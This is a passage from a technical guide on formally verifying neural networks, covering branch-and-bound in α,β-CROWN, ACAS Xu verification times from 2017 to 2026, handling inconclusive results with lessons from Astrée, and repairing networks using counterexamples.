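Mixed-integer programming suits small networks if the optimiser starts with tight limits on every unit's input. In the two-unit network from the first section, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 when the limits on u's input are −1 and 1. If the limits were −100 and 100, the bound would be 50.25, and the optimiser would have to split to get a useful one. α,β-CROWN therefore calculates limits with α-CROWN before it passes a small network to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

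In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and Gurobi on its own on eight simple, satisfiable properties of ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

### One branch-and-bound loop

α,β-CROWN follows these steps when it splits on ReLUs:

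1. Search for a counterexample by following the network's gradient within the input region.
2. If the search fails, bound the output over the whole region. If the bound is good enough, the property is proved. Otherwise, put the problem on a list of open cases.
3. Take a batch of open cases and split each one on an unstable unit, making one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive.
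4. Bound all the new cases in parallel. Drop those whose bound proves the property, and put the rest back on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

The first step can save a lot of work. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), this step found every counterexample in four sets of image-classification problems, so the verifier started splitting only on properties that were true or that it never settled.

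In the small network, f = u − 2v, with u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x between −1 and 1. To prove that f never exceeds 0.6, the verifier has to improve on the initial bound of 0.75. Suppose it splits on v. In the active case v = x − 0.5, and the upper line for u is still (x + 1)/2, so:

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x

Over the whole region this can be as high as 3, at x = −1. But v is active only if x is at least 0.5, so the verifier adds β(x − 0.5) to the bound, where β is zero or more. (This is the β in the tool's name.) The added term is never negative when v is active, so the bound remains sound. At β = 1.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75. The inactive case also gives 0.75, so splitting on v has not helped.

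Splitting on u instead, as in the first section, finishes the proof after three bound calculations, including the initial one. If the verifier starts with v, it has to split both cases again on u, for a total of seven calculations. In a large network, a poor early choice can double the work in the same way, and the verifier may make many such choices.

Recent versions of α,β-CROWN reduce this problem by using each split to narrow the limits on other units. If v is active, x must be at least 0.5, so u is active too and f = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. If v is inactive, x is at most 0.5, and the tighter upper line for u also gives a bound of 0.5, so splitting on v is now enough. The tool's developers say in the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues that this technique, Clip-and-Verify, more than halved running time on one set of control problems.

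The verifier can also look ahead by fixing one unit temporarily and recording which other units this forces to be active or inactive. In the small network, it would record that v is inactive whenever u is. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* adds this to α,β-CROWN for image networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. With lookahead, the verifier proved more properties and took less time on average on all four sets of problems. The lookahead took only 0.2% to 6% of the running time.

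Some tools also choose which open case to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) ranks cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Its greedy version can get stuck in one part of the search, so another version sometimes tries lower-ranked cases. A good order helps if the property is false, but makes little difference if it is true, because the verifier then has to prove every case.

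### Checking every possible input

Christensen and colleagues checked every grid point for rounded inputs. This needs no verifier, but the time it takes depends on how fine the rounding is. Five 8-bit inputs have 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations. At 100 million evaluations a second, checking them all takes about three hours. This speed requires about 1.3 trillion multiplications a second for an ACAS Xu network, which is realistic for a modern graphics processor. At the desktop speed of 46 microseconds per evaluation, the same check would take 1.6 years.

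Finer rounding soon makes this check impractical. With 10 bits per input, it takes 130 days at the faster speed. With 16 bits, it takes about 380 million years, and checking a property that confines each input to a tenth of its range would still take nearly 4,000 years. But 8 bits may be too coarse, because they divide ACAS Xu's range of 60,760 feet into steps of about 240 feet, almost half the distance that counts as a near-collision. The developer can give more bits to the inputs that need them, as long as the total stays near 40.

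Unlike with branch and bound, the developer can calculate in advance how much computation this check needs. It is a good choice when rounding does not harm performance and the number of combinations is manageable.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues reported these running times for the ten ACAS Xu properties in 2017:

| Property | Runs finished | Average time per finished run | Runs timed out |
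|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2.7 hours | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 38 minutes | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 11 minutes | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.4 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 50 hours | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 11 hours | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 28 hours | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 hours | 0 |

The 166 finished runs took about ten days in total. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network. Reluplex took 6 seconds to check the region within a distance of 0.01 of one point, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. A region ten times as wide took over 2,400 times as long. Around another point, a distance of 0.1 took 863 seconds.

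By 2019, a tool that split inputs could prove property 1 on all 45 networks, with a limit of three hours per network and no parallel processing. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) compared two rules for choosing which input to split. On property 3, the better rule reduced the average depth of the search from about five splits to two. On property 2, it left two of 34 networks unsettled, while the other rule left four.

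Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The instances include property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. At that limit, the whole set takes at most six hours.

The comparison overstates the progress in algorithms because the 2026 tools ran on much faster hardware. Developers have also had nine years to tune their tools to these particular networks. For example, Alberti wrote an α,β-CROWN configuration for ACAS Xu that bounds 1,000 boxes at a time, uses plain CROWN, and skips the initial attempt to prove the property without splitting. Verifying a new controller of the same size may take longer. Even so, six hours allows for much longer runs, and nothing in the record suggests that a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs still requires heavy computation.

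### Image classifiers that still time out

Image classifiers are much harder to verify, even after certified training. On the six certified networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, or 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts took about 832 machine-hours without producing an answer, nearly half of them on the wide CIFAR-10 network.

Timeouts can take up most of the running time because each one uses the full time limit. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on 500 images for each of several networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per property. On the networks for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, α,β-CROWN settled 421 properties. The other 79 would have used 13.2 of the 14.6 hours if they had all run to the limit. On a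 harder set called Marabou, 307 unsettled properties would have used 51.2 of the 51.7 hours.

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how long verification takes. On handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN took 31 hours to check 960 images on a fully connected network with five layers of 100 units, but only 1.5 hours to check 929 images on the larger of two convolutional networks.

### Estimating the cost from a pilot run

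A verifier can count the unstable ReLUs as soon as it has calculated its first bounds. This count limits the depth of the search, because no branch can split the same unit twice. If the count is zero, no splitting is necessary. But a large count doesn't always mean a long search. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and Reluplex's deepest chain of splits was 69 for property 8 and averaged 22 for property 3.

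A pilot run gives a better estimate. Suppose a developer wants to check 10,000 images with a limit of 600 seconds per image, and 8 of 50 randomly chosen images time out. At that rate, timeouts in the full run would take about 270 hours. Because the sample is small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 29%, or 140 to 480 hours. Even with that range, the developer can tell whether the job will take days or months.

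The pilot should also record how long each answer takes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses a five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN had solved the vast majority of its competition instances by then and longer runs added little. Shorter limits can also be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran many queries, so it limited branch and bound to 45 seconds for each. In its main results, 1% of queries timed out for digits and 5% for an aircraft taxiing network, which ran without a graphics processor.

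These limits do not suit every tool. Manino and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with a 900-second limit and found that correct answers arrived fairly evenly throughout that time. Almost a third of the inconclusive results came within seconds because many tools rejected the problem, so more time would not have helped in those cases.

A pilot also cannot show how long any single property will take. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out that slight changes to a problem can make a solver search very differently and change its running time. If only ten properties matter, the simplest approach is to run all ten with a short limit and then rerun the unfinished ones with a longer one. If the limit goes from 1 minute to 10 and then to 100, the repeated work adds at most 11% to the time for the longest runs.

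### Stopping hopeless runs early

Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time lost to timeouts with a model that predicts, every ten seconds, whether the verifier will finish within its 600-second limit. They stop the run if the model is at least 99% confident that it won't. The model uses information the verifier already has, including the number of unstable ReLUs, the first bounds, and how close the attack came to a counterexample. It also uses measures of the search's progress, such as the share of branches the verifier has proved.

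Across three verifiers, the method saved 64% of the running time on average. It identified 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs that had lasted more than ten seconds. For α,β-CROWN on the Marabou problems, it cut the running time from 51.7 hours to 2.5 hours, and the number of settled properties fell from 193 to 192. The worst loss was on a small convolutional network, where the method saved 20% of the time but missed 10 of 979 answers.

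The savings don't account for the time needed to train the model. Kaulen and colleagues first ran every problem to the end and then simulated early stopping on the recorded data, using four-fifths of each set to train the model and the rest to test it. A developer would have to run hundreds of similar problems in full before saving any time. This would probably save time overall for a developer with thousands of images to check, but it would not for one checking ten properties of a single controller.

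Early stopping also produces no extra proofs. It helps estimate what share of images a classifier handles robustly, because a few missing answers hardly change the estimate. A developer who needs to prove one specific property gains only an earlier warning that the current approach will probably fail.

### Tuning the verifier

Better settings can make a verifier faster. In 2022, König, van Rijn and Hoos used automated configuration, in which a program searches for settings that work well on sample problems. They built a portfolio of settings for the optimisers inside two mixed-integer verifiers, reducing CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. The search has to run the verifier many times, so it makes most sense for large batches of similar problems.

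α,β-CROWN also depends on its settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calls careful tuning crucial for strong results, although it uses the standard settings to keep its own comparisons fair. One setting that depends on the hardware is the number of cases in a batch. The paper uses 1,024 for digit networks but only 16 for TinyImageNet. Even a small oversight can matter. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found that α,β-CROWN's competition script used only one processor core and had to change it.

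A developer without time to tune a verifier could start with NeuralSAT, which its team says needs no tuning. It came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, so the lack of tuning does not seem to hurt its performance much.

### Repeating proofs after retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights, so every retraining means running all the proofs again. For ACAS Xu, rerunning them after each of 20 retrainings would take at most five days in total at the 2026 limits. At Reluplex's speed, it would have taken about 200 days, not counting the runs that timed out. For the six certified image classifiers, timeouts alone took an average of 139 hours per network.

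Retraining can change verification results even if the data and accuracy stay the same. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* trained ten networks for each of two image sets, changing only the random seed and stopping training at the same accuracy. The share of images proved robust varied greatly between networks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a retrained network will keep the old one's properties or take the same time to verify.

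Verifiers can reuse some work while the weights stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies this to finding the largest distance at which a network is locally robust, which takes a series of runs at different distances. If a combination of unit modes contains no counterexample in one region, it contains none in any smaller region inside it, so later runs on those smaller regions can skip it. Retraining changes the weights, so the verifier can no longer rely on these results. It therefore takes less computation to run a falsifier on each new version during development and attempt the full set of proofs only for versions that might be released.

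### Hardware and licences

α,β-CROWN ran in the 2026 competition on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a graphics processor with 24 GB. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, six hours for ACAS Xu would cost $15, and the 832 hours of timeouts on image classifiers about $2,080. Published times often come from more expensive machines. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, gave each run an 80 GB graphics processor and 448 GB of memory.

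Licences can complicate the choice of tool. In the table of participants by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi for some benchmarks, CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and PyRAT has a closed-source licence. Vibecheck, which came second, needs no external licence. For a small controller, rental and licence fees will probably be much smaller than the cost of the engineers who write the properties and set up the tool. For large image classifiers that need new proofs after every retraining, computing time can become a significant expense, so the budget should include the expected number of retraining rounds from the start.

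## Dealing with an inconclusive result

Some properties remain unresolved even after a developer raises the time limit and tunes the verifier. The developer must then decide what to tell the authority about them and what to try next.

### Why an authority gives no credit for "unknown"

In certification, the burden of proof is on the applicant, who has to show that a system meets its requirements. An inconclusive result leaves the requirement open, and under DO-333 the developer has to verify it in some other way. In VNN-COMP, the burden is on the tool that claims a violation. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept the claim only if that tool supplies a valid counterexample. That works for a competition, but an authority with the same rule would approve any network for which nobody had yet found a counterexample.

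The output of the two-unit network from the first section, for example, never exceeds 0.6 but does exceed 0.4. An incomplete verifier reports "unknown" and the same upper bound of 0.75 whether the limit is 0.6 or 0.4, so the developer can't tell from the result whether a violation exists.

### What the output reveals about the cause

Competition tools report "unsat" when they have proved a property and "sat" when they have found a counterexample. When a tool reports neither, the cause determines what the developer should try next.

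If the bounds are too loose, an incomplete tool usually stops quickly and reports "unknown". A complete verifier may still settle the property. The last bound shows how far the proof fell short. For example, the bound might be 0.75 when the limit is 0.6.

A timeout often means easier methods have already failed. The tool NNV, for example, samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries coarse bounds, then tighter ones, and finally an exact analysis that runs until it finishes or reaches the time limit. The verifier may also have made a lot of progress before the timeout. Even if it has proved 99% of its cases, the developer gets no proof, because the verdict applies to the whole region.

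Numerical failures appear as error messages, solvers that don't converge, or counterexamples that turn out not to violate the property when someone runs the network on them. In 2026, the competition organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still got full points. The result didn't count against a tool that claimed a proof, so two tools could give opposite answers and both score points. A developer should treat such a case as undecided and consider 64-bit arithmetic, which might resolve it, since more time won't.

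Tools that avoid returning "unknown" also call for caution. SobolBox reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found by sampling and optimisation contains no violation. Its description in the competition report calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", so they cannot replace a proof for certification.

### Whether "unknown" amounts to failure

The authority treats both undecided and violated properties as unmet requirements. The difference matters to the developer because more computation cannot remove a counterexample, but it may show that an undecided property is true. Rejecting a network over an undecided property could therefore mean discarding a safe one.

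Checking every possible input can sometimes settle a region that the verifier left undecided. If the region covers a tenth of the range of each of four inputs, and the deployed system rounds each input to 10 bits, the region contains about 110 million possible inputs. A program could check them all in about a second on a fast graphics processor, or in about 84 minutes on a desktop computer.

Reluplex timed out on property 7 of ACAS Xu, so its completeness gave Katz and colleagues no advantage over an incomplete tool. Incomplete tools can also give conclusive answers, as Airbus found with its flight-control software.

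### How Astrée reached zero false alarms

Astrée is a static analyser, a tool that checks programs without running them. It looks for run-time errors in C code, such as division by zero, numbers too large for their type, and reading past the end of an array. It calculates a set that contains every state the program can reach, and raises an alarm wherever that set includes an error. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, describes such methods as sound but incomplete. Astrée never misses a run-time error, but some alarms are false because the set also contains states that never occur. An alarm is equivalent to an inconclusive result until someone investigates it.

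| Program | Lines of C | Alarms at first | False alarms at the end | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A340 primary flight control | 132,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Unnamed Airbus control program | About 200,000 | 467 | 0 | About 6 hours |
| Airbus A380 flight control | About 1,000,000 | Not published | 0 | 14 hours |

The A340 result dates from November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The starting figure of 1,200 false alarms comes from *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, in which Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) report reducing it to 11 by June. They don't name the program they analyzed, but it has the same number of lines as the A340 program. For the A380, the running time and the absence of false alarms come from IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), and the program's size comes from Cousot (2007).

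Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, describe in *Astrée* how they dealt with the 467 alarms on the unnamed program. Many came from a routine for which Astrée calculated a range at least 200 times too wide. No setting could fix this, so the tool's developers added an option, which reduced the count to 327. Most of the remaining alarms came from a routine that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. These differences were always greater than 1, but Astrée analysed all the table positions together and couldn't rule out a difference of zero. The engineers made it analyse each position separately, and the count fell to 11. This is the same case splitting that a complete verifier does, except that the engineers chose where to split.

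Some of the last 11 alarms were real. One concerned a division by the sum of two hardware readings that could both be zero. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) describes another, which concerned a number too large for its type, a case most compilers handle without trouble.

Souyris and Delmas wanted no false alarms because a person would have to work backwards through the code from each one, which is slow and error-prone. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines of code, clearing the alarms by hand would take several person-years.

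Astrée shows that a developer can get a conclusive answer without a complete algorithm, but its success may not carry over to neural networks. Its developers spent two years adapting it to a family of very similar programs before the A340 result. According to *INS*, from the French research agency ANR, a later version for a different kind of avionics software, with 1.6 million lines, could analyse the whole program after four years but still raised many alarms. The Airbus engineers could also read the code to decide whether an alarm was real. Nobody can do that with a network's weights, so the counterexamples a complete verifier can produce are more valuable for networks than they would have been for Airbus.

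### Counting cells in an invented example

Suppose a controller has four inputs, and the developer divides the range of each into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. (The figures in this example are invented.) The system doesn't round its inputs, so the developer can't check every possible input. A complete verifier runs for up to a minute on each cell. It proves the property in 9,730 cells, finds counterexamples in 150, and reaches no answer in 120.

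Between 150 and 270 cells contain a violation, so the property is false for the region as a whole. It would still be false if the verifier proved all 120 undecided cells. The developer can claim only that the property holds in the 9,730 proven cells, although large parts of the other 270 may be safe.

Reporting that the controller is 97.3% safe would be wrong, because the system won't spend equal time in every cell. If it spends 30% of its operating time in the 270 unproven cells, the proofs cover 70% of that time. A single flight may also pass through many cells. If each flight visited 50 cells chosen at random, about 75% would enter at least one unproven cell.

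The percentage also depends on how the developer draws the cells. Cutting every proven cell in half would raise it from 97.3% to 98.6% without proving anything new. Even if the developer knew how often each cell occurs, the proofs would give only the probability of being in a proven cell. The probability of safe operation could be higher, because an unproven cell may be harmless, or lower, if the property leaves out a hazard.

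### Remedies and their costs

The developer should first try remedies that use only computing time, because these leave the network and the safety claim unchanged. The table continues the invented example.

| Step | Proven | Violated | Undecided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 9,730 | 150 | 120 | – |
| Split the undecided cells | 9,790 | 160 | 50 | Up to 32 hours of computing |
| Raise the time limit | 9,803 | 162 | 35 | Up to 17 hours of computing |
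| Tighten the bounds | 9,813 | 162 | 25 | Days of specialist work |
| Narrow the operational design domain | 8,873 | 114 | 13 | Restrictions on use |
| Weaken the property | 8,898 | 94 | 8 | A new safety argument |

Halving the range of each of the four inputs splits every undecided cell into 16 parts, so the 120 cells need 1,920 runs of up to a minute each. A complete verifier already splits the problem internally, but when the developer splits it, each part gets its own verdict, and the developer keeps the proofs for the other parts if one times out. In the example, this settles 70 cells, ten of which contain counterexamples. If 100 parts, spread over the other 50 cells, remain undecided, raising the limit to ten minutes for each part takes at most another 17 hours.

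If extra time settles few cells, the developer can try to tighten the bounds with cutting planes or mixed-integer programming. This needs a specialist and sometimes a new idea. For example, the static analyzer Astrée at first raised false alarms on digital filters because it enclosed their values in boxes and octagons. Each step of a filter rotates the set of values slightly, so a corner of the rotated shape always stuck out of the original. Astrée's developers solved this by using ellipses, and Cousot and colleagues argue that an automatic procedure working from counterexamples would have had great difficulty finding that shape.

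Narrowing the operational design domain changes the developer's claim. In the example, excluding the highest speed range removes 1,000 cells, of which 940 are proven, 48 violated and 12 undecided. This doesn't restrict the aircraft's operation if it can't fly that fast. Otherwise, operators have to accept a speed limit, and something has to enforce it. Airbus made similar assumptions when it gave Astrée the ranges of the program's inputs, and Souyris and Delmas note that the analysis is sound only if such information is true.

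A developer can also weaken the property, for instance by allowing a steering angle of 10.5 degrees instead of 10. Existing proofs remain valid because the new limit is looser. In the example, this proves 25 more cells, 20 of which contained violations of the 10-degree limit. But the developer has to justify the change from the application, for instance with evidence that the aircraft can safely tolerate 12 degrees. If the only reason for choosing 10.5 is that the verifier can prove it, the authority should reject the change.

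Retraining can make the network easier to verify. The lower and upper limits on an unstable ReLU's input have a negative product, so training can penalise negative products to push units towards staying active or inactive throughout the region. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) found that making the weights sparser (setting more of them to zero) was enough to make some previously intractable problems tractable. Improving ReLU stability then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. If every extra level of splitting doubles the work, a 13-fold speed-up allows fewer than four more levels in the same time, so it mainly helps with properties whose verification was already close to finishing.

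Retraining also invalidates every existing proof. In the example, 9,000 cells would be undecided again, and the developer would have to repeat the performance tests. That is a lot of work to settle eight cells. But the 94 cells with counterexamples may require retraining anyway, in which case the developer can train for stable ReLUs at the same time.

The last remedy is to leave the network unchanged and assign all 102 unproven cells to a runtime fallback. The developer then needs no proof about the network in those cells, but has to show that the fallback is safe there and that a monitor reliably recognises them. Because sensors have errors, the monitor will probably have to trigger the fallback in some neighbouring cells too. If the aircraft spends most of its time in the cells assigned to the fallback, the 8,898 proofs cover only a small part of its operation, and the developer should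 ask whether the network is worth keeping.

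## Using counterexamples to debug and repair the network

A counterexample gives a developer a specific input to debug. ReLU networks are continuous, so a network that clearly violates a property at that input also violates it at nearby inputs.

### Checking the input before acting on it

The developer should first reproduce the violation in the deployed software, since its arithmetic may differ from the verifier's, and then compare the output with whatever the network was meant to copy. For ACAS Xu, that is a lookup table. If the table gives the same bad advisory, the fault is in the table or the property, and retraining on the table won't remove it. If the table gives a different advisory, training introduced the fault.

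A counterexample may also be an input that never occurs. Suppose a verifier finds a counterexample to property 3 of ACAS Xu in a network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The aircraft are 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second, so they were 3,740 feet apart when the system gave that advisory one second earlier. The developer can run the networks on that earlier state. If the output is a turn, the aircraft cannot reach the counterexample along this path. At that speed an intruder takes about 30 seconds to cross the system's range, so there are about 30 earlier advisories to check.

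This argument holds only if the sensors detect the intruder at long range. If they first detect it at 1,800 feet, the counterexample is reachable. A developer who dismisses a counterexample as impossible should therefore write down the assumption that excludes it, remove the inputs that assumption rules out from the region, and run the verifier again. If an attacker can choose the inputs, as with malware or spam, the developer should not dismiss a counterexample just because it is rare in normal use.

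Closed-loop tools often flag a set of states without giving an input to replay. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated car whose controller was safe in 1,000 sampled runs, although their analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. The samples may have missed a rare violation, or the analysis may have reported a false one because it overestimates where the car can go. They repaired the controller anyway, which took 42 seconds and changed its action in 39 small cells of the state space. When a repair is this small, checking whether the violation is real may take more work than removing it.

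### What a complete verifier finds that an attack misses

In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple relied entirely on a gradient attack to find violations, so comparing its results with those of α,β-CROWN is a way to measure what a falsifier misses. The table gives the number of violated properties each tool found, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple's attack | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
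| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifiers) | 35 | 38 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 0 | 6 |
| SoundnessBench (synthetic tests) | 0 | 45 |

The attack found almost all the violations on the classifiers. It missed nine on ACAS Xu, but a better attack would probably have found some of them. α,β-CROWN took less than half a second on each of three that SuperSimple missed, which suggests that α,β-CROWN's initial attack found them before any splitting. SobolBox, which searches by sampling and optimisation, found 42 violations on ACAS Xu but only 203 on safeNLP, so it makes sense to run two falsifiers that work differently.

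The last two benchmarks are harder for attacks by design. The limits in ml4acopf were chosen by testing whether a simple gradient attack could easily find a violation. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden from such attacks, to catch verifiers that wrongly claim to have proved a property. Even complete tools struggled with it, given an average of 150 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations but also received one penalty, for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. Vibecheck found 39 without a penalty, and no other tool found more than 14.

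A developer can also use these counts to estimate how likely a property is to be false after an attack fails. Of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, 47 (25%) are false. Of the 148 for which SuperSimple's attack found no counterexample, nine (6%) are false. On safeNLP, none of the 418 properties left after the attack was false. On SoundnessBench, the attack found no counterexamples, so at least 75% of the remaining properties were still false.

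A quick attack is enough when the developer only wants faults to fix, because a counterexample is equally valid whichever tool finds it. It can also be enough for accepting a network if attacks have found nearly all the known violations on similar networks and a missed violation would do little harm. It is not enough if a single violation could be catastrophic, or if a supplier might have hidden a fault in the network. A failed attack is weak evidence that no violations remain once the developer has retrained the network against the same attack, because retraining removes the violations that the attack is good at finding.

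### Retraining on counterexamples

The usual repair procedure is a loop:

1. Run a verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, add its counterexample to a list.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network satisfies the property at every input on the list and still performs its task as well as possible.
4. Return to step 1.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) formulates step 3 as minimising J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x on the list. θ is the network's weights, J measures how badly the network does its task, and g is negative when the network violates the property. The full repair problem has the same form, but its constraint covers every x in the input region. Instead of handling these infinitely many constraints, the loop starts with a short list and adds to it until the list is sufficient.

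Ordinary retraining also needs a correct output for each counterexample. For ACAS Xu, the developer can take it from the lookup table that the network approximates. For local robustness, the correct output is the class of the original image. A controller trained by trial and error has no such reference, so someone has to work out a safe action.

*SpecRepair* (2021), by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, needs no labels because it turns the property into a function that is negative wherever the network violates it. A global optimiser searches for inputs where this function is negative, and retraining penalises the violations the optimiser finds. A verifier then checks the repaired network, so the final guarantee doesn't depend on how thorough the search was.

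When Boetius and colleagues repaired a digit classifier, a gradient attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and running the attack first made repair much faster. But the verifier often found more counterexamples after the attack stopped finding any, and the network then needed several more rounds of repair.

They also measured success rates on linear models that predict where a record is stored in a database. The property limited each model's prediction error, and the rates include models that already satisfied it.

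| Method | Stricter error limit | Looser error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros, an earlier repair loop | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Exact optimisation | 72% | 97% |

The exact method finds a repair whenever one exists, so under the stricter limit no method could have repaired the 28% of models it left unrepaired. SpecRepair failed on about a fifth of the models that could be repaired. The exact method works because a linear model with one input has its worst error at one end of the input range, so each property needs only two constraints, whereas a neural network can have its worst error anywhere in the region.

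### Why the loop may never end

In the two-unit network from the first section, a repair can move the fault instead of removing it. Suppose the output must stay at or below 0.4, and the developer can change only b in

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − b),

which starts at b = 0.5. The output peaks at x = b, where it equals b, so the worst counterexample is x = 0.5. The smallest change that lowers the output there to 0.4 is b = 0.45. But now the peak is at x = 0.45, where the output is 0.45. The next repair gives b = 0.425, and the one after that b = 0.4125. Each round halves the excess, so b never reaches 0.4 and the loop never ends. A small safety margin solves the problem. If every repair has to lower the output at the counterexample to 0.39, the fourth repair gives b ≈ 0.397, and the verifier can prove the property.

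Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for linear models, and for single ReLU units if the input region is a box. In both cases the worst counterexample can always be a corner of the region. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the list can never grow beyond 32. For neural networks with an unbounded input region, they give examples in which the loop runs forever. The case that matters most in practice, repairing all the weights of a network over a bounded region, remains open. (The example above doesn't settle it, because only b could change.)

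The proofs also require the verifier to return the worst counterexample, but most verifiers stop at the first one they find. For example, suppose the model f(x) = θ − x must not be negative for x between 0 and 1, and repair keeps θ as small as the counterexamples found so far allow. The worst counterexample is x = 1, which makes repair set θ = 1 and ends the loop immediately. If the verifier instead returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continues towards 1/2, θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

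Boetius and colleagues found no sign of this problem in practice. On ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, finding the worst counterexample usually meant fewer rounds, but each search took so much longer that stopping at the first counterexample was faster in most cases. A developer can therefore use an ordinary verifier, but should limit the number of rounds.

A repair can also break another property. Lowering b to 0.397 reduces the output at x = 1 from 0 to about −0.21. If a second property requires an output of at least −0.1 there, the repaired network violates it. The loop should therefore include every property from the start.

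### Solving for the weights directly

Some methods calculate the new weights instead of retraining. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Sotoudeh and Thakur, changes a single layer. If each unit's mode is fixed, the output at a given input is a linear function of the changes to that layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change that meets the requirement. In the small network, let Δ be the change in the weight on ReLU(x). At x = 0.5 the requirement is 0.5·(1 + Δ) ≤ 0.4, so the smallest change is Δ = −0.2.

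Changing an earlier layer could switch units between modes, so the output would no longer be linear in the changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this with a decoupled network, in which the original weights determine which units are active and the new weights are used to calculate the values. In their worked example, the repair must bring the outputs at two inputs into given ranges by changing any of four weights. The linear program's solution changes only two of them, by 0.6 and about 1.13. If such a program has no solution, changing that layer alone cannot repair all the points in this way, and the developer can try another layer.

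This guarantee covers only the listed points. It can be extended to a region because the repair leaves the linear pieces of a decoupled network in place, so enforcing the property at the corners of each piece is enough. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Boetius and colleagues describe the regional guarantee as limited to two-dimensional input spaces. For ACAS Xu, that would mean fixing three of the five inputs.

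Goldberger and colleagues (2020) also aim for the smallest change to the weights, but use a verifier to compute it. Boetius and colleagues credit them with introducing the repair loop in a similar form. Keeping the weights close to their original values needs no training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's behaviour stays close. Setting Δ to −0.2 changes the small network's output for every positive x, whereas lowering b to 0.397 changes nothing below x = 0.397. A developer should therefore measure the repaired network's performance on its task rather than rely on the size of the weight change.

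### Repairing a fault that began earlier

In a closed loop, the output that needs changing may come well before the violation. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to match the other vehicle's speed, so if the gap is 30 metres, no action can prevent a crash. The repair has to change what the controller does while the gap is still at least 40 metres.

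Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, repairs a controller by working backwards from unsafe states. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that would avoid it. If there is none, it moves back one step and searches for a safe sequence that is one step longer. It then chooses one action for each cell of the state space so that all the repairs are compatible. The resulting patch leaves the controller unchanged everywhere else. ReachECO works on controllers that give one fixed action per cell, so it can't repair an ordinary ReLU network.

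They compared it with other methods on a cruise controller. Some methods received a description of the states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

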